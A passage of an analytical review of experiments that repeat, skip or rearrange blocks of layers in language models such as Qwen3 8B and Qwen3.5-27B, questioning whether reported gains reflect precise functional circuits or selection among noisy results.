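Ng had not used these benchmarks to choose the block, so the gain is unlikely to be the result of a lucky choice among thousands of blocks. But the average gain was only about one point.

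Repeating a single middle layer several times almost always made the model worse, and the few improvements were within the noise. Ng concludes that the middle layers form "circuits", groups of layers that carry out a complete operation and work only as a whole. On this account, repeating one layer achieves little because it repeats only part of the operation, while repeating the whole group lets the model refine its result a second time.

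The clearest example is a newer model, GLM-4.7. Repeating a block that starts at layer 35 helps with math only if the block ends between about layer 43 and about layer 46. The emotion scores show no similar benefit, so if these layers form a circuit, it is specific to one kind of task.

On math, by contrast, repeating a block of layers in Qwen2-72B seemed to help almost wherever the block started, as long as it ended before about layer 60. The exceptions were very short blocks at the bottom of the model. Many of the helpful blocks cross the model's midpoint. If there were a transition layer there, the blocks' lower layers would have received hidden states in the wrong format on the second pass, and the scores should have collapsed.

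### One layer can provide most of the gain

In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng repeated the search on the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. The search covered all single blocks, single layers run up to eight times, and 3,024 combinations of blocks. A prediction model trained on these results then ranked two million further arrangements. Ng retested the 397 most promising candidates on larger sets of 120 math questions and 139 emotional scenarios. For all but four of them, another candidate was both smaller and better.

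| Layers repeated | Math gain in points | Emotion gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | +1.8 | +9.5 |
| 31 to 33 | +2.1 | +9.7 |
| 30 to 34 | +2.8 | +9.8 |
| 26 to 33 | +2.8 | +10.1 |

Ng takes this as support for a circuit around layers 30 to 34. However, repeating layer 33 alone produces 94 percent of the largest emotion gain, which should be impossible if the circuit works only as a whole. On the small question sets, running layer 10 three times also raised the math score by 7.7 points.

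The math gains were much smaller in the retest. Repeating layers 24 to 34 had raised the score by 12 points on the original 16 questions, but repeating any of the four blocks in the table raised it by no more than 2.8 points on the larger set. The mix of questions was different, but a search that picks the best of thousands of noisy results also generally overestimates the gain from the one it picks.

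### Blocks with one-layer precision

*CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) makes the strongest case for precise edges. It claims that useful blocks are typically three to five layers long in models with 22 to 40 layers, and that shifting a block by one layer in either direction removes the gain or harms performance.

Panuganti's sweeps can't establish this, because they moved the blocks in steps of five layers, testing ten blocks in Qwen2.5 7B and twelve in Mistral 7B. The claim also fits poorly with the paper's method, which predicts useful blocks from statistics of the hidden states. Panuganti counts a prediction as successful if it is within two layers of the best block, but according to the paper's claim, such a block should be useless.

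In Mistral, repeating layers 2 to 4 raised the score on a reasoning test from 29.4 to 70.6 percent, while repeating layers 2 to 6 lowered it by 5.9 points. All these figures are multiples of 1/17, which suggests that the test had only 17 questions. If so, repeating the longer block would have led to just one fewer correct answer. On a broader set of 250 questions, repetition lowered Mistral's score from 52.8 to 47.2 percent.

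On the same 250 questions, four models with up to 3 billion parameters (three sizes of Qwen2.5, and TinyLlama) improved by 0.4 to 10 points, while Qwen2.5 7B lost 1.6 points. Ng's gains came from repeating middle layers in much larger models, whereas Panuganti found useful blocks in the first quarter of the layers or at the very end. Together, the results therefore aren't evidence for one kind of circuit at a predictable depth.

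### Every block of Qwen3 8B

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) tested all 666 blocks of neighboring layers in the 36-layer model Qwen3 8B, once by repeating each block and once by skipping it. The paper measured accuracy on six subject areas of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question.

The results changed at two boundaries, layers 6 and 25. Accuracy collapsed when a block containing layers from both sides of layer 6 was either skipped or repeated. Skipping went from harmful to roughly neutral past layer 25. Repeating a block at layers 18 to 22 raised accuracy slightly above that of the intact model. The layers' output-token distributions, compared using a symmetric KL divergence, also changed sharply at layer 6 and resembled each other past layer 25. Westerhoff and colleagues caution that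 this evidence is correlational and comes from one model and one benchmark.

Another experiment on the same model supports the first boundary. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) repeated a seven-layer window at different positions in Qwen3 8B. This destroyed the model if the window started in the first seven layers, helped if it started at layers 8 to 16, and was neutral or harmful if it started higher up. Counting from 0, the windows that start in the first seven layers are exactly those that contain layer 6.

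Layer 6 is also where Qwen3 8B creates its massive activation. Skipping a block that contains this layer removes the activation, while repeating a block that starts before layer 6 and includes it feeds the activation into layers that normally run before it exists. The boundary may therefore depend more on the first token's state than on a change in how the model represents text. One could test this by repeating such a block for every token except the first.

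The boundary at layer 25 may depend on the test. On multiple-choice questions, the last layers can do little harm once earlier layers have determined the answer. But when Song and colleagues had the same model write out its answers to math problems, removing layer 35 caused a large drop in accuracy.

### Comparison with three geometric phases

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) also divide the stack into three parts, but they studied unaltered models. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, they trained a tuned lens for each layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models. They then found the directions in the hidden state that each lens corrects most strongly and measured how similar these directions are in neighboring layers. The similarity rises in the early layers, stays nearly level, and then falls toward the end.

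The three phases take up 19.8, 59.0 and 21.2 percent of the depth on average, with spreads of 6.9, 12.4 and 8.6 points. That puts the boundaries at about 20 and 79 percent. In Qwen3 8B, layers 6 and 25 are at 17 and 69 percent. Layer 6 is close to the first boundary, while layer 25 is about ten points, or three to four layers, before the second.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Lombardo and colleagues split each curve at its midpoint and look for one bend in each half, so their method always finds two boundaries. The first and last phases also take up a nearly fixed number of layers, especially in Qwen2.5, so their share of the depth shrinks in deeper models. A match in percentages therefore depends partly on which models are averaged. Lombardo and colleagues made no interventions and describe their evidence as correlational.

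Its other measurements suggest a gradual change. With the tuned lens, the model's final prediction already ranks first at layer 1 for a fifth to a third of tokens, and this share rises steadily through all three phases. With the logit lens, almost none of these predictions show up until the last phase. So information about the next token builds up over the whole stack, while the change into the output format happens over roughly the last fifth.

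### A different program for each question

In *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) searched for the best arrangement of layers for each question, instead of repeating one block for all inputs. (They are not the Li and colleagues who studied normalization.) They used a tree search that skips and repeats blocks of up to four layers. They found shorter arrangements for more than 75 percent of the questions that a model already answered correctly, and arrangements that corrected more than 60 percent of its wrong answers.

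The search checks arrangements of layers against the correct answer until one produces it. On the easier ARC questions, six models with original scores between 24.8 and 76.0 percent all reached exactly 95.8 percent. Most of these questions have four options, and at least one of eleven random guesses would be correct 95.8 percent of the time. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows that such a score is weak evidence of reasoning.

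A usable method has to choose the arrangement of layers without knowing the answer. In *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) trained a small network, called a router, to do this for math problems and reported that it improved accuracy. Westerhoff and colleagues repeated the study with six models and confirmed that a search with access to the answers finds more solutions by repeating layers than by skipping them, and the most by combining the two.

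They could not confirm that the router chooses well. In the original setup, it helped only where the prompt had made the model answer in the wrong format, and using one fixed arrangement of layers for all questions corrected the format better than the router did. With a prompt that prevented the format problem, the router's first choice was always the ordinary layer order.

The successful arrangements were also fragile. When an arrangement with several changes had corrected an answer, undoing one change made the answer wrong again 45 to 67 percent of the time, depending on the model. This fragility need not mean that the layers form precise functional units, because the search selects arrangements that happen to turn a wrong answer into a right one, and a small change can easily reverse that. Wrong answers close to the right one were about 1.5 times as likely to be correctable as distant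 ones.

On MMLU-Pro, many corrections depended on the position of the right option. When Westerhoff and colleagues shuffled the options, the layer arrangements that had corrected Qwen3 8B's answers did worse than the ordinary layer order. The small gain from repeating layers 18 to 22 comes from the same model and benchmark, so it also needs to be tested with shuffled options.

The typical length of a useful block depends on the search method. Li and colleagues reported that 57.7 percent of the blocks in successful arrangements were single layers. The share of single layers was only 21 to 38 percent in five of six models with a search that could change longer blocks at every step.

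### When a second pass pays

Repeating m of a model's N layers multiplies the computation per token by about (N + m)/N. Sukthanker and Cameron therefore ask whether a repeated block beats two alternatives: the same model with the same training but no repetition, and the best use of the same computing power without repetition. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes with and without a repeated block and averaged their scores on two math benchmarks.

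| Model | Without repetition | With repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.5% | 85.9% |

Only the smallest model gained from repetition, and it also beat the best alternative use of the computing power. Part of its gain came from finishing answers that would otherwise have run past the length limit. The unrepeated 0.8B model rose to about 54 percent with a simple rule that cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer. When this rule was applied to both versions, the repeated one still scored higher, with 57.3 percent against 54.8 percent.

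Adding a repeated block to Qwen3 8B without training, using the small steps of Chen and colleagues, raised accuracy from 89.4 to 91.4 percent on GSM8K and from 76.0 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500. Neither gain was statistically significant.

The best place for the repeated block also varied. Chen and colleagues recommend the middle of the stack, and Ng found the best blocks of Qwen3.5-27B there. But Sukthanker and Cameron searched the 4B and 9B models of the same family and found that the block that best preserved text prediction was at the start, in layers 1 to 8 and 0 to 7 respectively, so early layers can sometimes be repeated. Repeating blocks that started at layers 13 to 20 made prediction worse.

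### Units, selection or boundaries

Precise block edges could mark functional units or boundaries between representations, or they could result from selecting the best of many tested blocks. Selection alone can produce large apparent gains. If no block had a real effect and each of 3,240 independent measurements had a standard error of 3 points, the best block would still appear to gain about 10 points. Real measurements are less independent, because neighboring blocks share most of their layers and all blocks are tested on the same questions. Chance gains therefore tend to cluster in neighboring blocks, and these clusters have edges even if the model has no functional unit there.

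Selection doesn't explain Ng's leaderboard result or the gains that survived retesting. These results show that repeating some blocks helps, but not that the blocks have exact boundaries. The evidence that a block must be repeated whole is weak, since repeating only layer 33 of Qwen3.5-27B gives most of the gain from repeating the longer blocks around it.

A boundary between representations should appear at the same depth across different operations and tasks. Layer 6 of Qwen3 8B comes closest to meeting this test. It stands out when researchers skip blocks, repeat them or compare the layers' output distributions. The most useful single-block changes for math problems also tend to exclude layer 6 and the area around layer 25, which gives the second boundary some support beyond multiple choice. I think layer 6 is best explained as a boundary, though the massive activation may create it.

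One could test the narrower blocks directly by choosing the edges on one set of questions, then shifting the block one layer at a time on a larger, new set. If the gain disappeared at the same edges again, selection would no longer be a plausible explanation.
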